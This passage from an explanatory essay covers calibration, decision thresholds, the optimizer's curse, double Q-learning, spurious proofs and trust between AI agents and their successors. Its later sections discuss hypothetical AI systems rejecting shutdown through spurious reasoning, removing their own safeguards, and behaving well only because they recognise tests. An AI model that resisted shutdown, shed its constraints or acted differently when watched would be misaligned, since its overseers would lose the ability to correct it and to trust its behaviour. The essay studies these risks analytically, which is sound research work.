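Because the permitted gains are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the large trader never gains as much as $1 in total. This implies a limit for every single trader that holds on every day, which the standard itself doesn't provide. The kth trader on the list, with a maximum loss of b dollars, enters the large trader with weight $2^{-k-b}$. The weighted losses of all the others add up to at most $2. If the kth trader has gained G dollars, then

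$$2^{-k-b}\,G \le 1+2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G\le 3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

The limit is $12 for the first trader on the list, which has a maximum loss of $1, and about $7.6 × 10^30 for the hundredth. If the seller of sevens were the hundredth trader, it could sell about 2 × 10^31 shares at a profit of 40 cents each before the algorithm had to correct its price. There is also no limit on how long this takes, because the trader waits for each digit to be settled before selling the next share, and settling a digit can take arbitrarily long.

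On any day, the algorithm also gives a price of 0 to every statement that the large trader is not trading, which is all but a finite number of them. A claim and its denial can therefore both have a probability of 0 simply because the algorithm has not yet evaluated them. A controller that took such a 0 literally as the probability that a pipe would burst would open the valve.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. For every list of prices it tries, it has to check the large trader's gain under every way of labelling the traded statements true or false. With 100 statements, each list requires about 1.3 × 10^30 checks. Garrabrant and colleagues write of "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". In 2020, David Krueger and Garrabrant's coauthor Andrew Critch noted that bounds on how much computation it needs were still missing. A designer can make the algorithm faster by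 allowing only quicker and simpler traders, but it then learns only the patterns those traders can find.

"Uncomputable convergence bounds" means that no program can tell in general how long the prices take to get close to their final values. A program that could tell would also be able to compute the final prices to any accuracy. It could then go through the statements of arithmetic one by one, adding either the statement or its denial to the axioms, whichever had a clearly positive probability given the earlier choices. The result would be a consistent set of axioms that settled every question in arithmetic, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce one. The same argument applies to inductive coherence, so the external reviewer was right to suspect in 2016 that nobody could compute how far its early probabilities are from the final ones.

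A different theory could do better on speed, but it could not satisfy every reasonable demand. One demand is that a reasoner become certain of a general law as it sees every instance confirmed. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that meet this demand while also staying open-minded about unproved statements and respecting even very weak logical constraints. Logical inductors give up certainty about general laws.

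Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but many practical methods share its idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim to have built a practical tool, but they hope that designers will one day be able to relate practical reasoning methods to logical induction in the same way.

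### What measured calibration adds and misses

Measuring calibration does give a guarantee at a fixed moment. Suppose a tester takes a random sample of 1,000 claims from those that a system holds at 90%, works out which are true, and finds that 900 are. For a sample of m claims, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the proportion of truths in the sample differs from the proportion in the whole collection by t or more:

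$$\Pr\big(|\text{sample proportion}-\text{true proportion}|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

With 1,000 claims and t = 0.043, the right-hand side is just under 5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that between about 86% and 94% of all the claims the system holds at 90% are true. This result does not depend on how the system behaves in the limit. Lower error rates take more testing to confirm. A tester needs to check about 3,000 claims from a group without finding an error to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand claims in that group is false.

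The guarantee holds only if the tester samples from the claims the system will face in use and can find out whether they are true. The second condition is hard to meet for logical uncertainty because the claims that matter most are often ones nobody can work out. The tester ends up sampling easier claims instead.

Measured calibration can also make a good reasoner look bad. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a group are equivalent, and their truth depends on whether one distant digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't compute these digits should give every statement 50%. After four groups, she has assigned probabilities to 1,111 statements, and the 1,000 in the last group are either all true or all false. So either at least 90% or at most 10% of the statements she gave 50% are true, although she has made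 no mistake. If the digits are unpredictable, a logical inductor also ends up at 50% on this list, so by that standard her answer is right.

A bad reasoner can also be well calibrated. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 90% to each of 1,000 claims. Of these, 800 are simple truths, and the other 200 are 100 claims and their denials. Exactly half of those 200 are true, so 900 of the 1,000 claims are true and the system is perfectly calibrated. Yet it is 90% sure of both the claim and its denial in each of the 100 pairs. A trader could sell it bets on both sides of each pair for $1.80, pay out $1 on whichever is true, and make a certain profit of 80 cents a pair, or $80 in all.

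The logical induction criterion would allow this too, because $80 is a finite amount. But a tester can run a finite test. She can choose a set of claims, a few trading strategies and a budget in advance, and measure how much the strategies win. Both the $80 and the $400 from the sevens would then count as faults with a known date and size. Such a test finds only the errors that the chosen strategies can exploit, so its value depends on how well the tester chooses them.

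A tester who sells both sides of a contradiction makes the same profit whichever side is true, so she can look for that profit even among claims that nobody can settle, where she cannot measure calibration. She would still miss some errors there, such as a system being 99% sure, for no reason, that a distant digit of pi is a 7, because a system that gave the denial 1% would lose nothing to this strategy.

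## Working out when wrong confidence leads to a harmful act

A wrong probability can cause harm only if a person or system acts on it. Whether the error changes their decision depends on the stakes, because an act that risks a greater loss requires more confidence.

### How much confidence an act requires

Suppose the controller of the water network is considering a new valve schedule. If the schedule works, it saves b, and if it fails, it costs L. Keeping the old schedule gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the new schedule works, its expected value is

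$$p\,b-(1-p)\,L,\qquad\text{which is positive only if}\qquad p>\frac{L}{L+b}.$$

Suppose the schedule saves $1,000 if it works and causes $999,000 of damage if it fails. Then b = 1 and L = 999, in thousands of dollars, so the controller should act only if it is more than 99.9% confident that the schedule will work.

A calibrated controller that is 95% confident keeps the old schedule, so the city only misses a small saving. An overconfident controller assigns 99.99% probability to claims of this kind, although only 95% of them are true. It calculates that the new schedule is worth about $900 and adopts it. The true expected value, in thousands of dollars, is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 999 = −49, an average loss of $49,000 each time it acts.

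If a fraction q of such claims are true, acting on one is worth (L + b) × (q − threshold) on average. With these stakes, each tenth of a percentage point by which q falls below the threshold adds $1,000 to the average loss.

| How often the claim is true | Controller's confidence | Does it act? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | No | $0 |
| 95% | 99.99% | Yes | −$49,000 |
| 99.8% | 99.95% | Yes | −$1,000 |
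| 50% | 80% | No | $0 |
| 99.99% | 95% | No | $0, missing a gain of $900 |

The controller that assigns 80% when the right figure is 50% is badly overconfident but does no damage, because both figures are below the threshold. Another controller is overconfident by only 0.15 percentage points and loses money, because the threshold lies between its figure and the right one. The average size of a system's calibration errors is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they are. The direction of an error also matters, because too little confidence can cost at most b, the missed saving, while too much can cost up to L.

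Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding this rule to the tests developers use to compare language models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer would score one point, "I don't know" would score zero, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.999 the penalty is 999 points, the same stakes as in the water network.

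They find that most of the popular tests have no penalty for mistakes. L and the threshold are then both zero, so guessing is the best strategy however unsure the model is. One of their examples is a request to decrypt a message when the calculation is infeasible. "I don't know" is a valid answer, but a test without penalties still rewards a guess.

### Whether systems apply the threshold

Even a calibrated system can do harm if it ignores the threshold, and language models often do. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2025 on questions from several sources, including a very hard expert exam, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident, but the models kept answering almost everything.

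Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the expert exam, this raised the scores of all ten models in their main results. But at penalties of 10 or more, all ten still scored below zero, which is the score for declining every question. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 58 percentage points, and an outside threshold can't make a system safe when its confidence is that far off.

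Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two problems by telling small open models the probability that their answer was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored 0.037. In a related test, offering "I abstain" as a reply raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed that share. So a system that abstains often may be responding to the wording rather than the risk.

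Moon cites other work in which larger models did decline more questions as the threshold rose, though GPT-4o declined 47% even at a threshold of 10%. The wording of the instructions also affects larger models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the instructions used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27b, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Designers can avoid this problem by having ordinary code outside the model compare confidence with the threshold, which takes almost no computing power, but they still need a confidence figure they can trust.

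More computing power helps if the system is wrong or unsure because it hasn't finished a calculation. The controller that is 95% confident might simulate the schedule and either prove it safe or find the flaw. More computing power does much less to correct overconfidence the system learned in training. Designers may also give a more capable system bigger jobs, which raises L. If a failure costs $999,999,000 and success still saves $1,000, the threshold rises to 99.9999%. A tester would then have to check about 3,000,000 claims without finding an error, instead of about 3,000.

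### The optimizer's curse

So far the controller has considered a single plan. Planning software usually compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Choosing this way makes it overconfident about the plan it picks, even if its estimates are right on average.

Suppose a system compares 100 plans that are all worth exactly 0. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it isn't biased about any particular plan. But it picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest positive error. On average, it will expect that plan to be worth about 2.5, and it will get 0.

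Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. With three worthless plans, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks when the plans really differ in value, because the plan that looks best is then more likely to be the best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation of error apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. Their 2006 figures were 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

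The curse also makes a system act when it should not. Suppose carrying out any of the 100 plans uses up 1.5 units of value, so the system acts only if its highest estimate is above 1.5. It would act about 7% of the time if it considered one worthless plan, but it acts 99.9% of the time when it considers 100, and it loses 1.5 units each time it does.

Whether more computing power helps depends on how the system uses it. Suppose each estimate is an average of simulations, so that four times as many simulations halve the error. A system with four times the computing power could run four times as many simulations of the same 100 plans, and the expected disappointment would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. If it considered 400 plans instead, the expected disappointment would rise to about 3. A system that searches more widely without estimating more accurately therefore becomes more overconfident, although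 the growth is slow. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations for N plans, and even a million worthless plans produce a highest estimate of only about 4.9.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the system should have expected before it made the estimate. Suppose the true values of plans of this kind have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, and the errors have a standard deviation of e. If both are normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

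$$m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{estimate}-m).$$

For the 100 worthless plans, m and s are both 0, so every adjusted estimate is 0 and the system does nothing. If the true values vary as much as the errors, with s = e = 1, the formula halves every estimate. On average, the best-looking of 100 such plans has an estimate of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, so halving the estimate gives the correct average value.

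This works because the adjusted figure is the average true value of all plans with that estimate. The system chooses using only the estimates, so its choice gives no further reason to expect disappointment. But the remedy depends on knowing m and s. A designer who wrongly assumed that s = 1 for the worthless plans would halve the highest estimate to 1.25 instead of reducing it to 0. For a plan unlike any that people have tried, there may be no good figure for m or s.

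Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, tested them on a set of questions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. They then checked the results on 600 separate questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When the model reused the same 16 questions in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

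Shrinking the estimates corrected most of this error within a round. With 16 questions, the unadjusted advantage of the winning versions was 5 points too high on average, while the adjusted one was within 0.6 points of the truth. Yet over whole runs, a rule based on such adjustments did not produce better instructions than keeping the highest scorer. Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky score may act as a safeguard, because later versions have to beat it. The adjustment still matters to anyone deciding whether the final version is good enough to use, since that depends on its true performance.

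### Q-learning and double Q-learning

The 2016 reviewer for Open Philanthropy thought that work on a similar problem in Q-learning was a better example of safety research than MIRI's theorems. A Q-learning system estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every action, it moves its estimate towards

$$\text{reward}+\gamma\,\max_a Q(s',a),$$

where s′ is the new situation, Q(s′, a) is the current estimate for action a in that situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Taking the maximum selects the highest of several uncertain estimates, so the result is usually too high. The system then uses it to estimate the value of earlier situations, which spreads the error.

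van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, work out the size of the error in a simple case. If m actions are equally good and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, learned from different experience. The system picks an action using one set and takes that action's value from the other. With the 100 worthless plans, the system would pick a plan using the first set, but the second set's estimate for that plan would be 0 on average. If the system acts only when the estimated value is above 1.5, it would go ahead about 7% of the time instead of 99.9%.

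Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the idea on 49 Atari games. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, overestimated values in all 49. The games involve no chance, so the errors came from the network's imperfect approximations. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%, a modified version called Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. It did worse than DQN in some games, including Centipede, where it scored about half as much.

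Overestimation did not always lead to bad play. DQN played Pong perfectly despite slightly overestimating its prospects. If a system overrates every action by the same amount, the best action still ranks first. But an Atari player always has to make a move. A system that can decline to act compares its best plan with a fixed threshold, so overrating every plan equally could push a harmful one above the threshold.

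*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN is only a partial remedy. Its second set of estimates is an older copy of the first, so the two share many errors. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) reports that the original Double Q-learning method tends to underestimate action values slightly. Underestimating is less harmful than overestimating when a failure loses far more than a success gains.

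A larger network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of van Hasselt and colleagues' examples, a more flexible curve matched every known point exactly but was less accurate between them, which made the overestimates worse. Extra computing helps more when it produces a second estimate with different errors.

### Errors concentrated where the system acts

Even a separate check can miss some errors. In an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a decision-maker fits a straight line to past results for randomly assigned treatments of every strength from 0 to 1. The line predicts that the strongest treatment is the best, but that treatment achieves nothing. This can happen even when the line fits the past results almost perfectly, because very few of them are from treatments near full strength. Holding back some of the results to check the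 choice doesn't help, because they also include very few treatments near full strength.

Average calibration can hide a failure of this kind. Suppose a system makes 10,000 claims at 99% confidence and 100 of them are false. It is perfectly calibrated. But only 200 of the claims trigger an irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and 60 of the 100 false claims are among them:

| Claims held at 99% | Number | False | Error rate |
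|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger an irreversible act | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All others | 9,800 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

If a correct act gains 1 and a mistaken one loses 50, the threshold for acting is about 98%, so the system acts on all 200 claims. It calculates an expected total gain of 98, but it actually gains 140 from the correct acts and loses 3,000 from the mistaken ones.

A system's errors could be concentrated among the claims that lead it to act harmfully. Claims that lead to irreversible acts may be rare in training, so the system has had little chance to learn about them. The optimizer's curse also concentrates errors there, because the system acts on the claim "this plan will work" only when the plan looks better than the alternatives, and a plan is more likely to look better if the system has overestimated it. The usual calibration measures would not reveal the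 problem, because they group claims by confidence and not by the acts they trigger.

A random sample would miss the problem too. If a tester checks 1,000 of the 10,000 claims, she should find about ten false ones, just as the system's 99% confidence implies. About six of those will be among the 20 or so claims in her sample that trigger an irreversible act, but she won't notice unless she looks at those claims separately. Before she starts, she has to single out the claims that trigger such acts. If she checks just 20 of those 200 claims, she has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one error and will probably find about six.

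Correcting a system's confidence on one kind of question may not help with another. Moon adjusted models' confidence to match their accuracy on one set of trivia questions, then used the adjusted confidence to decide which questions they should answer from a different set. With a 75% confidence threshold, this scored worse than giving the models the option to abstain. A logical inductor would eventually do better, but too late to help with the first 200 irreversible acts.

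More computing power could reduce the errors in both groups, or it could make the dangerous ones harder to notice. Suppose an upgrade removes all 40 errors from the 9,800 routine claims but none from the 200 claims about irreversible acts. The overall error rate falls from 1% to 0.6%, so the system looks more reliable and people may check it less, but it is still wrong about 30% of the irreversible acts.

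### When calibrated weakness is dangerous

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the hope that systems could recognise when they are likely to make mistakes, which would make them useful where they perform well and harmless elsewhere. One of its examples is an autonomous vehicle that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. The alarm makes the vehicle safe only if somebody can take over in time. A calibrated system can still cause harm if it has no safe way to stop.

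**No harmless default.** Suppose the old valve schedule is no longer safe, so that keeping it costs D on average. The controller should then adopt the new one if

$$p>\frac{L-D}{L+b}.$$

With b = 1, L = 999 and D = 500, again in thousands of dollars, the threshold falls from 99.9% to 49.9%. A calibrated controller that is 95% confident should now act, because its expected loss is $49,000, compared with $500,000 if it does nothing. Acting is not a mistake, but it still causes a disaster one time in twenty. A stronger reasoner might have found a schedule that works 99.99% of the time, with an expected gain of $900. Failing to find that schedule costs the weaker reasoner about $50,000 on average.

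More computing power reduces this problem if it helps the controller find a better plan. The network's engineers could also reduce it without improving the controller's reasoning, by installing a relief valve so that doing nothing is safe again.

A default can also be safe at first and become unsafe later. Suppose pressure is rising and a main will burst in an hour unless the controller opens the right one of ten valves, but working out which one takes a week. The controller gives each valve a 10% chance of being the right one, which is perfectly calibrated, and opens one. The main bursts nine times out of ten, but it would always burst if the controller waited until it was sure.

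A computer 200 times faster would finish the calculation in about 50 minutes and save the main. But faster computers do not always give a system more time. If the deadline depends on how fast other automated systems act, as it might for trading programs or cyber defences, upgrading every system could shorten the deadline as much as it shortens the calculation.

A system can be good at acting but bad at foreseeing consequences. It can be well calibrated on the questions it considers and still miss the one that matters. Suppose the controller can redesign how 100 pumps and valves operate. When it is 99.95% confident that a new schedule will deliver the water at lower cost, it is right 99.95% of the time. But some pairs of devices interfere with each other. For example, two pumps that start together might overload a shared power line.

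There are 4,950 pairs, and the controller has time to check 50. If each pair independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious damage, there is about a 39% chance that at least one unchecked pair will. The controller's 99.95% is accurate, but it doesn't measure this risk. If its designers also made it estimate the chance of any serious damage, a calibrated controller would put that chance at about 39% and keep the old schedule. The weakness is dangerous when nobody makes the system account for side effects, or when it has no safe alternative.

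More computing power makes this worse if the system's ability to act grows faster than its ability to foresee the effects. Suppose an upgrade lets the controller run 1,000 devices and check 500 pairs, ten times as many of each. The total number of pairs rises about a hundredfold, to 499,500, so serious damage is almost certain if the risk per pair stays the same.

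## Reasoning about its own choices, its successors and its goals

The water controller's calculations were about pipes and pumps. An AI system may also have to work out what it will do, whether to trust a system it plans to build, what its goal requires, or how another program will act. The answers can depend on how the system reasons about them, and more computing power sometimes makes the outcome worse.

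### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the rules of the situation, and it decides by proving theorems. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give it this procedure:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y.
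2. If the search finds one, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

This looks harmless, since the $5 bill is worth less. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "P is provable from the axioms of arithmetic" and $\vdash P$ for the fact that the axioms do prove P. Löb's theorem is:

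$$\text{if}\ \vdash(\Box P\to P),\ \text{then}\ \vdash P.$$

Anyone who trusts the axioms of arithmetic believes "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove this about a particular P only if they also prove P. For example, they can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" unless they prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

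Now let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

- Suppose P is provable. Then a long enough search finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5.
- It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
- It doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
- So if P is provable, P is true. The agent knows its own code, so its axioms can prove this too.
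- By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid and P is true. The agent mistakenly reads "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a prediction of what it would get by taking the $10. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

### Why more proof power does not help

An agent with less time does better. Its search ends before it reaches the proof, so it follows the third step and takes the $10.

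The procedure is lopsided because a proof can only lead the agent to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what each bill yields and then takes the better bill. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But in a more complicated world, proofs of the true payoffs get longer while spurious proofs hardly do, so the agent can find a spurious proof first.

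An agent can choose badly even if it can find out whether any statement is provable. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. The agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. For each bill, it asks in a fixed order whether taking it provably yields $0, $5 or $10, and it stops at the first yes. Suppose it asks about $0 first for the $10 bill and about $5 first for the $5 bill. If "I don't take the $10" were provable, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" would be provable too. The agent would then compare $0 with $5 and take the $5. So if "I don't take the $10" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore takes the $5.

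The agent takes the $10 if it asks about the highest possible payoff first for both bills. If there were a proof that it leaves the $10, the agent would value that bill at $10 and take it, so no such proof can exist. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type, no other search order guarantees the best choice for every set of payoffs.

An earlier patch by Vladimir Nesov, known as playing chicken with the universe, is based on the same idea. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, the agent never finds such a proof, and spurious proofs of this kind never arise.

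The patch has a safety drawback, because a water controller that followed it could never prove that it won't flood the town. If a mistaken axiom let it prove this, the controller would open the floodgates. Benson-Tilsen also points out that the agent undermines its own self-knowledge, and that an agent able to rewrite its code might remove the patch.

### Absurd expectations that stay calibrated

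Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. To value an action A, such an agent needs the probability of each result B if it takes A:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}.$$

If an agent is certain that it won't take action A, its expected utility conditional on taking A is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the value defined but not necessarily sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore evaluates the right path on the assumption that its circuits are damaged.

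Suppose an agent can take a left path worth 5 or a right path worth 10, but if its circuits are damaged, it will crash on the right path and lose 100. The agent believes it would go right only if it were damaged, so it values going right at −100 and goes left. Its beliefs are perfectly calibrated, because its circuits really are damaged on the rare occasions when it goes right, so a calibration test would not detect the problem.

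Designers can make the agent act at random now and then, at moments it can't predict, so that it discovers the right path is worth 10. But a random action can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might get away with one unpredictable theft, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant whose policy was to steal. Random trials are also a poor way to learn how to operate floodgates, because one wrong action could cause a flood.

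Soares argued that an agent needs probabilities for logically impossible cases to reason about its options. His example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two copies of one program play it. Each copy should notice that if it cooperates, so will the other. But the program's output is a mathematical fact, so one of the statements "this program cooperates" and "this program defects" is as impossible as a wrong digit of pi. To compare the two options, the program has to give each some probability. Soares concluded that sound reasoning about alternatives seems to require a way to handle logical uncertainty. The reviewer he was answering thought that handling logical uncertainty depends on reasoning about alternatives, but not the reverse.

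Soares may be right that such probabilities are necessary, but they are not sufficient, because the agent on the left path has them and still chooses badly.

### How much harm a spurious proof could do

An agent with this flaw might reject a safe option, such as shutting down, because it has "proved" that the option is worthless. It would then never try the option and learn otherwise. An attacker could also exploit the flaw. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post, describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside and acts on any valid proof that an action is best. A malicious program gives it a spurious proof, which passes the agent's checks because it is valid.

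Most systems avoid the problem by treating their own action as an outside input. The water controller can simulate the pipes under each valve setting without predicting which setting its own program will choose. Benson-Tilsen accepts that evaluating actions this way gives correct results. He studies agents that do reason about what their own program will choose, because an agent might need to do this to recognise copies of itself.

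Demski and Garrabrant take the example to show that nobody knows how to define the consequences of an action for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They do not predict that intelligent machines will be unable to choose the larger bill, so the example is better evidence of a gap in theory than of a likely accident. The practical risk is limited to systems that choose by reasoning about their own code, or that deal with copies of themselves or good predictors of their behavior.

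### The Löbian obstacle

An AI system may build or train a successor, or change itself into one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that, for safety, a system that starts out with safeguards must also have no motive to remove them later. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

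The early work concerned agents that demand proof. *Working through a small tiling result* has a small example, in which a bot counts as good if it takes a chocolate and approves only good successors. Suppose the bot approves a successor s whenever it can prove that s is good. To approve an exact copy of itself, it must prove that the copy approves only good successors. This means that for every s it must prove

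$$\Box\,\text{Good}(s)\to\text{Good}(s).$$

Let s be a bot that refuses the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, this conditional yields a proof that s is good, which is false by definition. Any axioms that proved the copy trustworthy would therefore also prove a falsehood, so a bot with sound axioms cannot approve even a copy of itself.

This is the Löbian obstacle. It would not matter if the bot could check every decision of its successor in advance, but a bot that could do this would have little need for a successor. *Embedded Agency* compares this to driving in a new city, where you plan the route and trust your later self with the details. An agent that accepts only proof cannot justify trusting its later self in this way.

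The obstacle by itself is not dangerous, because an agent that can't approve any successor builds none, and it stays safe if its present design is safe. The danger comes when somebody drops the demand for proof to get a more useful system, or when the agent trusts its successors on worse grounds. Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents which trust their future selves without reason may put off tasks forever. For example, a controller that must eventually close a valve leaves it open each day because it trusts the next day's controller to close it, so the valve never closes.

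One of the 2016 reviewers suggested a simpler solution: designers could add axioms stating that whatever weaker systems prove is true. An agent with 1,000 such layers of trust could approve a successor with 999, and so on down to an agent with none. Soares replied that this helps in a sense but treats a symptom. MIRI had no plan to run such agents and wanted to know why its best models of reasoning could not handle self-reference.

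### Whether probabilistic reasoners avoid it

Two internal reviewers of another MIRI paper in the 2016 assessment doubted that the obstacle would affect real AI systems. One shared Paul Christiano's scepticism and thought such problems "probably are non-issues" for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability on the kind of evidence people use. The other expected AI systems to use logic where it helped but not to work mainly by proving theorems.

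Löb's theorem needs the conditional "if it is provable, then it is true", with no exceptions. Someone who has found two mistakes in a thousand of her past proofs can give the next one a 99.8% probability of being right and act on it, without claiming that all her proofs are right. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that probabilistic agents would keep their properties.

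Trusting successors without certainty becomes riskier as the chain of successors grows. If each successor has an independent 99.9% chance of keeping its safeguards, the chance that 1,000 successors all keep them is only about 37%. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each step would need to be about 99.999% reliable. People can limit this risk by inspecting each successor, if they are able to judge it.

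Soares agreed with much of the first reviewer's view and said that people more or less manage to trust themselves. But he disagreed that relying on heuristics (rough methods that usually work) removes the problem. He argued that if heuristics approximate an ideal method that fails, they will probably fail too. For instance, self-defeating predictions also occur outside logic. If a woman will do the opposite of whatever you tell her she will do, no method lets you tell her correctly what she will do.

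Soares's reply depends on which ideal the heuristics approximate. Logical inductors, which Soares himself cited as a recent success, handle paradoxical statements about themselves and eventually trust their later beliefs. If practical systems approximate something like a logical inductor, his warning is much weaker. The remaining worry is that the inductor's guarantees hold only in the limit.

### Trust without Löb's theorem

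Demski has since come to agree with the reviewers about Löb's theorem. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for research assistants, he wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough. But he still considers trust between agents an unsolved safety problem. He wrote that people are "effectively in a fight with" an AI system that would remove its constraints given the chance.

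Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. They study updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. An agent using one version of UDT chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. If its rewards depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but we learn little about trust from this result, because the agent has already worked out everything it will ever do. It would also be infeasible to build a powerful agent this way.

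The other version chooses one response at a time and can fail to cooperate with itself. In Demski and colleagues' example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that it presses red on the other occasion, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself.

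The first theorem for this version assumes that such traps never occur. Demski and colleagues admit that it rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they look for better assumptions. An unreviewed note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, points out that the theorem also assumes logical omniscience, so it does not yet cover bounded reasoners, which include every agent that can be built.

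Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper in which any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. In the earlier paper, only special self-modifying actions could do so, and they always worked. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski now wants to model human intellectual progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to ask when the first should trust the second.

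Demski also argues against relying on track records, which the 2016 reviewer would do. According to MATS, he thinks intelligent agents can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often deliberately. A successor might behave well in 10,000 tests because it recognises that they are tests. This is a serious objection to judging a successor only by its past behaviour, but it does not show that a theorem about trust will be available in time to replace such evidence. Demski and colleagues write that their results are still far from offering significant practical advice.

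### Training a successor instead of writing one

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in 2025 that the case for studying such successors rests on an older picture of AI. MIRI once imagined a small program, written in readable code, that would improve itself step by step. Such a program would have to trust a successor whose code it had written but whose computations it could not predict. A modern AI system has a vast number of numerical parameters that nobody understands well enough to improve by hand. An AI working as a software engineer would therefore probably train a new system, much as human engineers do.

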